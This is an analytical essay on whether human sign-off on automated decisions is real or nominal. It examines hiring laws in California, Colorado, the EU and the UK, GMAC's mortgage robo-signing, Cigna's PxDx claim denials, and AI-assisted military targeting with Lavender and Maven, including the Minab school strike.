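California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, so it would not help any of the 400 applicants. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as work product,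 personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot, the employer may not use the output.

Dismissals at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse are the kind that legislators had in mind. A lawyer for the company told federal officials in 2018 that its system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon later said that supervisors could override the process. Between August 2017 and September 2018, it dismissed roughly 300 of about 2,500 full-time workers there for inefficiency. Under a law limited to "solely" automated decisions, an employer could at least argue that the possibility of an override takes its decisions outside the law. Under SB 947 that possibility is not enough, because an employer that relies primarily on the system still needs corroboration.

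The act also blocks a dismissal unless the reviewer finds something that supports the system's output. In most workplaces, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong lets the output through. But the support the act requires may be poor. If a worker's personnel file consists mostly of earlier warnings from the same system, a reviewer could comply on paper by using those warnings to corroborate the system's conclusion.

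The penalties are modest, at most 500 dollars per violation, and workers cannot sue. If each of the 300 Baltimore dismissals had been one violation of such a law, the maximum penalty would have been 150,000 dollars, or 500 dollars per worker, which is less than a week's pay at 15 dollars an hour.

California applicants have some protection under separate privacy regulations that also take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, these cover software that substantially replaces human decision-making, which means the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The 380 rejections fail the second condition. The employer would owe applicants advance notice and access to information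 about the system, but not necessarily an opt-out or a human appeal. The regulations waive the opt-out and appeal requirements for a tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### An override that nobody uses

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk. According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such systems be aware of the systems' limitations and of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop an output. The EU has postponed these duties for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027.

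The recruiter in the example probably satisfies Article 14. The software lets the recruiter open the application in 217th place and invite that person to interview, and no rule forbids it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the recruiter has a working switch but never touches it. Article 14 is mainly about what the system makes possible, so a missing override is more likely to violate it than an unused one. A regulator might still agree with the objection that a button for rejecting 380 people at once encourages automation bias. A separate article requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which this recruiter may well have.

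The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both protect European job applicants, so a Dutch employer who clicks to approve an AI's output could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act while breaking Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Law | Is the click on 380 people a real review? | What the employer owes them |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law, Article 22A | No | Safeguards, or meaningful involvement in each decision |
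| EU data protection law, on the Dutch draft guidance | No | The rejections are unlawful unless an exception applies |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, and the employer must also prove its review of the top 20 | A notice, and human review on request |
| California SB 947 | Not covered, because nobody was disciplined or fired | Nothing under this act |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably enough, because the recruiter could have overridden the ranking | Nothing further for the click itself |

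None of these laws gives every applicant a right to have someone read their application. A recruiter who shuffled 400 paper forms, read 20 and threw away the rest would leave just as many unread without automating any decision. But every form would have a one in twenty chance of being read, whereas the person in 217th place on the ranked list has no chance, and if many employers use the same software, perhaps no chance with any of them. That is a reason to treat the two methods differently, although shuffling may well produce worse hires.

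### Better records or better reviews

A common complaint about such tests is that they will improve the paperwork without changing the reviews. The US Chamber of Commerce goes further and argues that Colorado's presumption could discourage review. Crenshaw (2026) made this argument to the attorney general in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The October draft presumed that an AI output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would also apply to a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. In Crenshaw's view, it therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and removes the incentive to have people review anything.

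Crenshaw is right that a recruiter's agreement with the software does not prove that it influenced the decision, because a careful recruiter using good software will agree with it most of the time. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the test is whether the employer reviewed the output, and a decision against the output now counts as evidence for the employer. But I think the complaint about incentives is mistaken in treating the presumption as conclusive.

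The presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. An employer can rebut it if its staff really review applications, but not if they just click through them, so genuine review benefits the employer more than it did before.

The employer with 400 applicants could read every application, which would take over 33 hours. It could instead accept that the law covers its software, send automatic notices to the 380 and review the cases of those who ask. If 5 percent ask, that is 19 people, and at twenty minutes each the reviews would take six hours and twenty minutes. Faking a review for each of the 380 by writing a one-minute note would take just as long. On these illustrative figures, admitting the software's role may take no more time than faking reviews by hand. A bare click would be quickest, but it no longer exempts the employer from any of the law's requirements.

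The paperwork objection gets stronger if software writes the false notes, because a language model could produce 380 plausible reasons for rejection in minutes, each tailored to the applicant. An employer could also manipulate override records by telling recruiters to swap the candidates in 20th and 21st place now and then, and presenting the swaps as independent judgment. The swaps would make almost no difference to the employer because the two candidates' scores are nearly equal.

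Software logs are harder to fake than written notes. If the recruitment software records which applications a recruiter opens and for how long, a log showing 380 unopened files would contradict the recruiter's notes, however well written. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment to the attorney general appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asked for records of what reviewers actually considered. The Colorado statute requires employers to keep, for three years after a decision, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. An investigator who asked for the logs as well as the notes would learn much more about the review.

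There is little evidence yet on whether any of this changes what recruiters do. Colorado's rules have not taken effect, and nobody appears to have measured recruiters' behaviour before and after a comparable rule. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a company can lose because it cannot document its reviews. That gives other companies a reason to document theirs, but they could respond by improving the reviews or only the records. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for twenty years, recalls people asking recruiters how fast they had reached a decision, but cannot recall anyone asking them to show how they had reached it. An employer that recruits in several states could reduce some of the uncertainty by comparing how many low-ranked applications its staff open in Colorado and elsewhere.

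A British parliamentary committee has proposed a standard that records alone could hardly meet. In a report of 14 September 2026, quoted by Crick, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. These are recommendations to the government and do not change the law.

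A recruiter who starts with a ranked list will find it hard to form such a view. In the Dutch draft's example of a delivery company's complaints department, a human assessor and an algorithm start from the same complaint and each assess a different aspect of it. The recruiter could do something similar by reading a random 20 of the 380 low-ranked applications with the scores hidden. If 5 percent of the 380 were strong candidates, the chance of finding at least one would be about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The reading would take another hour and forty minutes, and the employer would learn something about what its software misses. This sampling would not satisfy the ICO, which expects meaningful involvement in the decision about every candidate, because the other 360 applications would still have had no review.

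### Who controlled the decision

Courts could also address nominal review through ordinary fault-based liability, by identifying the person or company that really controlled the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) describes such an argument by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spain and France. Silva Urdaneta proposes four conditions for effective control: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it and the power to intervene. Silva Urdaneta treats records of what happened separately, as evidence of control rather than a form of it. That distinction answers part of the paperwork objection, since complete records of a powerless reviewer's work would show only that the reviewer lacked control.

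On this view, a court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, rather than automatically blaming the signer, the employer or the software company. That would make it harder to use a recruiter or a warehouse supervisor as a moral crumple zone. In the recruiter's case, the software company could be at fault if it built a model that misreads career breaks, the employer if it allowed only two hours for 400 applications, and the recruiter if they had time to look further but went home early.

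The injured person must still prove causation, which is difficult in hiring. Silva Urdaneta mentions the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a claimant who cannot prove that they would have got the job can recover for the lost opportunity. Suppose the job was worth 40,000 euros more to an applicant than their next best option. If 400 people applied for one vacancy, an average applicant's lost chance was worth 100 euros. Few people would sue for that, and their claims would hardly deter an employer that saves more than 30 hours of reading. A driver whose account Uber's software wrongly closes loses work they already had, so their claim is worth far more and gives Uber a much stronger reason to have someone check the evidence first.

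## Mortgage affidavits and health insurance denials signed in bulk

People signed off on files in bulk long before employers used AI to rank applicants. In two American cases, the law required sign-off from someone who knew the file. For home loans, this was an employee who could swear to the facts of the loan, and for health insurance claims, it was a doctor who could judge whether the patient needed the treatment. The mortgage companies used no AI, and the health insurer, Cigna, used a program that did little more than compare two codes.

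### What a foreclosure affidavit is for

In many US states, a lender must go to court before it can take a borrower's home. It has to show that the borrower owes the money and has stopped paying, and that it has the right to collect. Lenders usually ask for judgment without a trial and support the request with an affidavit, a sworn written statement by an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan. The judge relies on that employee for the balance and the missed payments, as they would on a witness in court. If the borrower doesn't object, probably nobody else checks the figures.

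### Ten thousand documents a month

Jeffrey Stephan headed the document processing team at the mortgage company GMAC, whose parent is now called Ally. He testified in the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. This deposition, or questioning under oath before trial, took place in December 2009 for a Florida foreclosure case. The scandal began only after a second deposition, in June 2010, when a lawyer named Cox questioned him for a case in Maine.

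Stephan told Cox that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, possibly 10,000. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that neither he nor his team verified the information in them, and that he did not sign in front of a notary, although the courts required him to.

A full-time employee works about 168 hours a month. If Stephan had done nothing but sign, he would have had about 60 seconds per document at 10,000 documents a month, or 100 seconds at 6,000. That might be long enough to compare a loan balance with a computer screen, so his pace alone would not prove that he checked nothing, and his own testimony is much better evidence.

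Other companies worked in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* lists JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo among those whose signers gave depositions, and describes "robo-signing" as a few people signing many affidavits. Chase's managers together signed about 18,000 documents a month, according to the *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell*. Cottrell, one of the managers, conceded that she had no personal knowledge of her own, but said she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". If her staff did check the records, Chase's figures may have been right even though the wrong person swore to them. GMAC could not defend its figures this way if Stephan's team had verified nothing.

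### GMAC's defence and the settlement

In a statement printed in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, GMAC apologised for what it called a procedural error but maintained that the affidavits were factually accurate and that its internal review had so far found no misstatements. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, called the practice "a potential fraud on the court", the same outlet reported in *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer*.

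If GMAC was right about the figures, its borrowers would have lost their cases anyway, so the signer made no difference to the outcome. GMAC would also hardly have paid someone to sign thousands of affidavits if the courts had not required them. Robo-signing therefore meets both parts of the test for nominal involvement unusually clearly, and GMAC's own defence helps to establish the first. Because the signatures gave GMAC no assurance that the figures were right, it had to conduct an internal review to find out.

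Ally halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. In February 2012 Ally, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and two other large mortgage companies reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. One of its terms required anyone signing an affidavit to have personal knowledge gained by reviewing the company's records.

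It is less clear how carefully employees reviewed those records afterwards. In the Maine case, GMAC made further errors even after the court had started looking closely, and spent more on legal fees than the house was worth, according to emptywheel's *How Much More Foreclosure Fraud Is Under Seal?*. But those errors came before the settlement, so they don't show how well the later procedures worked. The number of affidavits that signers sent back for correction would be better evidence, but there seem to be no published figures.

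### How Cigna made refusals cheap

American health insurers generally pay only for medically necessary treatment. Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with the Capitol Forum in 2023, that they expect these doctors to examine patient records and use their expertise.

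Former executives said that refusing a claim after that kind of review could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it. For a cheap test, paying the bill cost Cigna less than reviewing the claim.

Cigna recruited Alan Muney in 2010 to find savings. His team listed the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for particular tests and treatments. Software compares each claim with the list, which the company calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna automatically pays the claims that match and sends the rest to its doctors, known as medical directors. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

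In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. An internal presentation that year estimated that adding the test to PxDx would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If ordinary review had cost $200 per refusal, Cigna would have lost about $65 each time and had good reason to keep paying the claims.

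Requiring a doctor's review had therefore protected patients even when the doctors caught no errors, because it made small claims too expensive to refuse. Crootof and colleagues would call this a friction role. That protection disappeared once a doctor could sign 50 refusals in a few seconds.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case shows that PxDx could produce a wrong refusal, but not how often it did. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

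### What an average of 1.2 seconds can prove

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It attributed the average to company documents but did not show the calculation. If the average is right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims.

The 1.2-second average could be a target rather than a measurement if it is one of the "handle times" that Cigna gave its doctors, which nobody has confirmed. Cigna's spreadsheets listed a handle time for each kind of task, such as four minutes for approving an expensive procedure in advance. Cigna described these as average times, but former Cigna doctors said they were maximums, according to a later ProPublica article quoted in Angry Bear's *Click and close*.

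A safer calculation uses only the number of claims, not the average. ProPublica saw an internal spreadsheet that listed how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. The table shows the longest average time three of the doctors could have spent on each claim if they had done nothing else for two months, or about 330 working hours.

| Denials in January and February 2022 | Longest possible average per claim | Total time at 1.2 seconds per claim |
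|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | 10 seconds | 40 hours |
| 80,000 | 15 seconds | 27 hours |
| 63,000 | 19 seconds | 21 hours |

Even on the most generous assumption, the busiest doctor averaged at most about ten seconds per claim. That is too short to open and read a medical record, so if the spreadsheet is accurate, this doctor cannot have read most of the patients' files.

Neither calculation shows how the doctors divided their time. One former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 claims took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors approved 99 refusals at that speed and then spent 100 seconds on the hundredth, the average would still be 1.2 seconds, and they would have looked properly at 3,000 of 300,000 claims.

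Time per claim is also a less useful measure when a doctor signs a whole batch. If all 50 claims are for the same test and have the same diagnosis code, the doctor could decide once that Cigna's policy excludes that combination and apply the decision to every claim. This is probably the best argument for such quick reviews, but the software has already compared the codes with the policy, so a doctor can improve on its result only by considering something else, such as the patient's history. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

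Speed also doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, since a test may be unnecessary whether or not a doctor looks at the claim. A more useful measure would be how often medical directors approved claims that the software had flagged, but there is no published figure.

Muney's description is stronger evidence than the average. He told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. Another former executive who helped conceive the system recalled worrying that it might fall into a "legal gray zone", until Cigna's lawyers approved it. That worry suggests why a doctor signed at all, although the executive spoke anonymously.

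### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments. It said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim. It also denied that PxDx uses AI or an algorithm. Cigna (2025) repeated in a court filing that PxDx is not an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether services are medically necessary.

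Cigna described its doctors' work more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed jointly with the patients suing it. The company said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

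Cigna (2024) also relied on Muney's explanation that PxDx let it cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. Like GMAC, Cigna argued that its results were correct. But a right to deny a claim does not settle who must make the decision, and Muney told ProPublica in the same interview that no doctor reviewed these claims. Ron Howrigon, another former Cigna executive, doubted that the company had built PxDx to speed up payments, since it had already been paying these claims.

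### The lawsuits

Six patients eventually joined a lawsuit filed against Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that because its doctors used PxDx, the doctors had made the decisions. The health plans included a promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans do not let an algorithm decide even if "a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. Reed Smith reads this as effectively a ruling on the merits. That is fair as to what the plans mean, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume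 that the patients' allegations are true, so the patients still have to prove what Cigna's doctors did.

The court ruled against the patients on other points. Their claim for unpaid benefits failed because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. Three of them, including the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had denied their claims by other means, and they offered nothing to contradict it.

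By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Each of its witnesses is giving one deposition for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The two sides proposed that arguments over whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected should end in March 2027. The court had scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027.

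### California's Physicians Make Decisions Act

In September 2024 California enacted SB 1120, which its sponsor called the Physicians Make Decisions Act. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* explains that the act regulates AI, algorithms and "other software tools", and leaves decisions on medical necessity to a qualified health professional. Cigna could therefore gain little by arguing that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm.

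The central requirement of the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) is not new, however. One sentence in the bill allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Judge Drozd quoted the same sentence from the existing law that the patients accuse Cigna of breaking.

SB 1120 requires the professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which a doctor who sees only codes could hardly do. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists transparency and auditability among the requirements. But the act sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could display a page of medical history beside each claim and the doctor could still click through within seconds.

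Cigna had argued that federal law on employee benefits overrides the older California rule. The judge disagreed because the rule regulates insurance, which states are allowed to do. He reasoned in part that requiring a professional to review claims makes insurers more likely to pay them. Cigna's estimates for the nerve test support this reasoning.

### How outsiders found out

Signing in bulk at GMAC and Cigna required only a large number of files and a signature that took almost no effort. The paperwork looked normal because each affidavit and denial letter carried a real person's name. Cox had to question GMAC's signer under oath to learn how the affidavits were signed. ProPublica relied on internal records and former Cigna employees, some of whom feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Maryland's insurance regulator said Cigna's system raised "some red flags", but only after a reporter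 described it.

Telling patients that Cigna had used PxDx did not help them much. Randall Rentsch, a patient in the California case, said in his complaint that a 2016 denial letter had mentioned PxDx, but that he only learned Cigna was using it to review his insurance claims from ProPublica's 2023 article. The judge ruled that he had brought two of his three legal claims too late, partly because of that letter. Cigna has since denied sending him a letter on the date he gave.

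An insurance regulator could repeat the ten-second calculation without a leak by asking how many refusals each doctor signed and how many hours the doctor worked. A very short average would show that the doctor could not have read the files, though a long one would not prove that anyone had. Cigna would have needed little new data, because it was already sending more than 70 of its doctors a monthly spreadsheet of their case counts, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation.

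## Military targeting: officers who approve targets chosen by software

Officers in some armed forces now approve software's proposals to attack people and buildings. Critics accuse them of signing in much the same way as Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals of fairly cheap medical tests. Outsiders have more trouble checking this accusation than they had with Cigna, because the files are secret and a victim's family can almost never question the approving officer under oath.

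### What the law of war requires

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but both accept that customary law obliges them to take precautions and respect proportionality.

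How much attackers can feasibly check depends on the circumstances, and a platoon under fire can check less than a headquarters that has had months to plan. The duty concerns a building's current status, which may have changed since the last report on it. Browne (2026) reports that Janina Dill, an Oxford expert on the laws of war, told the New York Times that attackers must "verify the status" of what they target and that failing to do so could violate international law.

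Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. A court can also convict them for war crimes their subordinates committed if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and did nothing.

None of these rules requires a signature or sets a minimum time for review. They are based on the assumption that people plan and decide, so an officer who accepts a name from a software-generated list takes on the duty to verify it. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the policies of Australia's allies and finds three different formulas for human involvement, all based on the same law. It also includes draft procedures for units, because there are none yet in official doctrine.

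### A directive about weapons, not target lists

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why the military uses a weapon, not manual control of it. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one system. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it was in the 2012 version.

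The directive does make it easier to develop and field a weapon if a human selects its targets. With some exceptions, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a human operator has selected, needs neither approval. The operator must act with "appropriate care", but the directive sets no minimum amount of checking. An operator who glances at a ranked list and picks a target has arguably still selected it.

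Software that only proposes targets probably falls outside the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A missile that flies to coordinates on the software's list is a weapon, but it counts as semi-autonomous once a person has chosen the coordinates. The senior review therefore does not examine the combination of software and missile, which the United States used in Iran in 2026.

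The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer updated in late March 2026. No later revision is known. Congress requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons that the military approves and deploys. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

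### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and through a formal group of government experts since 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, the group has considered proposals for political declarations and for regulation. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want to ban the weapons before they spread, but the United States does not support a ban. The forum works by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. As of March 2026, there was no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Separately, 58 states had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI that the US State Department issued in 2023.

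A ban limited to weapons that work without a human would give armies a reason to add a human. An army could keep a system legal by having a soldier confirm each target, as a lender might have a clerk confirm each credit score. Negotiators who want to prevent this would have to define what the soldier must do. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers target lists, which no weapon acts on until someone approves an attack.

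### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's account of Lavender, an AI system they said the Israeli military had used in Gaza to mark people for assassination (Abraham, 2024, in English as *‘Lavender’*). Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who all had "first-hand involvement" in using AI to generate targets, Common Dreams reported.

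The officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender. At its peak the system flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to +972 Magazine. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists without having to find out why the software had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, to make sure that the target was male. An officer in the report said they had added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval.

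According to the report, the army knew that the system had an error rate of about 10 percent. It approved general use of the lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about nine in ten were affiliated with Hamas.

Lavender was one of several systems. The Conversation describes two others: Habsora, also known as the Gospel, which identifies buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when a person flagged by Lavender returns home, often to their family. Officers therefore spent the 20 seconds deciding who the target was. How many bystanders would die depended on when and where the army struck, so somebody had to judge proportionality separately.

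### What a check for men can catch

Checking that a target is male catches one kind of mistake. The sources said the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women fighters, so a woman on the list had to be an error. The check cannot catch a man whom the software has confused with somebody else, or a policeman whose habits resemble a militant's.

Suppose officers reviewed all 37,000 names, one in ten was wrong, and one in ten of the wrong names belonged to a woman. That last figure is invented. The officers would remove the 370 women and approve the other 3,330 mistaken targets. At 20 seconds per name, the review would take about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks for one person working full time. However, the 37,000 are people the software flagged, and nobody has published how many of them officers approved or the army attacked.

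On these accounts, the approval was nearly nominal in its effect. A more important human decision came earlier, when someone in authority looked at the sample and accepted an error rate of one in ten. A sample of 400 can estimate the average error rate to within about three percentage points, but it cannot show which of the 37,000 people were misidentified, and the duty to verify applies to each target. If the raw intelligence was available and officers had time to read it, checking only the target's sex did not amount to doing everything feasible to verify the target.

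### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

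The denial contradicts the officers' account of what the software does, but not necessarily their account of how people worked. An army's rules can require independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. German judges drew the same distinction between rules and practice for banks in the SCHUFA litigation.

The 20-second figure, the error rate and the number of people flagged all come from anonymous testimony, as Nover notes of the first reports in *Israel's lethal AI*. The Guardian also covered the story, but its report is not independent, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). Six officers with direct experience are still better evidence than one, and they described their own conduct unflatteringly, which people seldom do without a reason. But some of them may have wanted to discredit the war, and their units may have worked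 differently from the rest. Without logs, outsiders cannot tell whether 20 seconds was typical or only one officer's habit for a few weeks.

### Maven's first day in Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek. In March, with the war under way, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

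The pace continued for weeks. The Washington Post (2026) reported that US forces alone had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Five people told the newspaper that the Israeli military was using Maven too. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives a later US total of 13,500 strikes, almost all supported by Maven.

If one officer had approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, he or she would have spent an average of about 86 seconds on each. This figure proves very little about how carefully officers actually review targets.

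For Iran, unlike for Cigna, no one has published how many cases each reviewer handled. If ten officers were working at any one time, they would have had over 14 minutes for each target, and fifty would have had 72 minutes. The number of approvals is also unknown. One officer might approve a group of targets together, one target might need several approvals, and officers may have rejected proposals that do not appear in the total.

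The work done before the war matters even more. In four weeks, 25 analysts could have spent four hours on each of the 1,000 targets. If they did, an officer who then spent 86 seconds confirming that nothing had changed might have been doing a sensible job. There is some sign that the military had a list of targets prepared in advance, because by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that it had mostly exhausted its designated targets in Iran.

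Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence and make sure a target is legitimate, but he did not give a figure. Sources quoted by Bloomberg said Maven had cut some work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which could reflect faster paperwork, less checking, or both.

### The school in Minab

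On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children. Early reports gave higher tolls, including at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

Press accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The military's databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, although children were attending school there. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using information this old shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

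Accounts differ on how an old record led to the strike on a school in Minab. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably an ordinary human error of war. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" (summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

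Bloomberg's account in October placed more emphasis on the software's role. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced the specialists' role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

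Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The New York Times, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

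Most of these accounts could be true at once. The error began in a database, and a planner working from paper files might have made the same mistake. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. But software can spread an old error by turning it into a recommendation that looks newly checked, and a faster process leaves fewer chances to check a recent photograph. Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed, even if the officers relied on it too much.

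If CNN's sources are right, the officers had enough information but failed to respond to the error, which the alerts should have helped them notice.

### How much checking was feasible?

A small error rate produces several wrong targets when the list is long. Suppose that one military site in 500 changes to civilian use each year and that the files are five years old. About ten sites on a list of 1,000 would then be civilian. These figures are hypothetical and are not estimates for Iran, but they show why it is not enough for a planner to know that most files are right.

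Finding the ten would mean reviewing all 1,000 again. At half an hour each, this would take 500 hours, or one working day for about 63 people. A headquarters that has been attacked without warning may not have time for this, but the United States chose when to begin this war, so the work looks feasible. Analysts could also have started with the oldest files, which the platform's alerts would apparently have identified.

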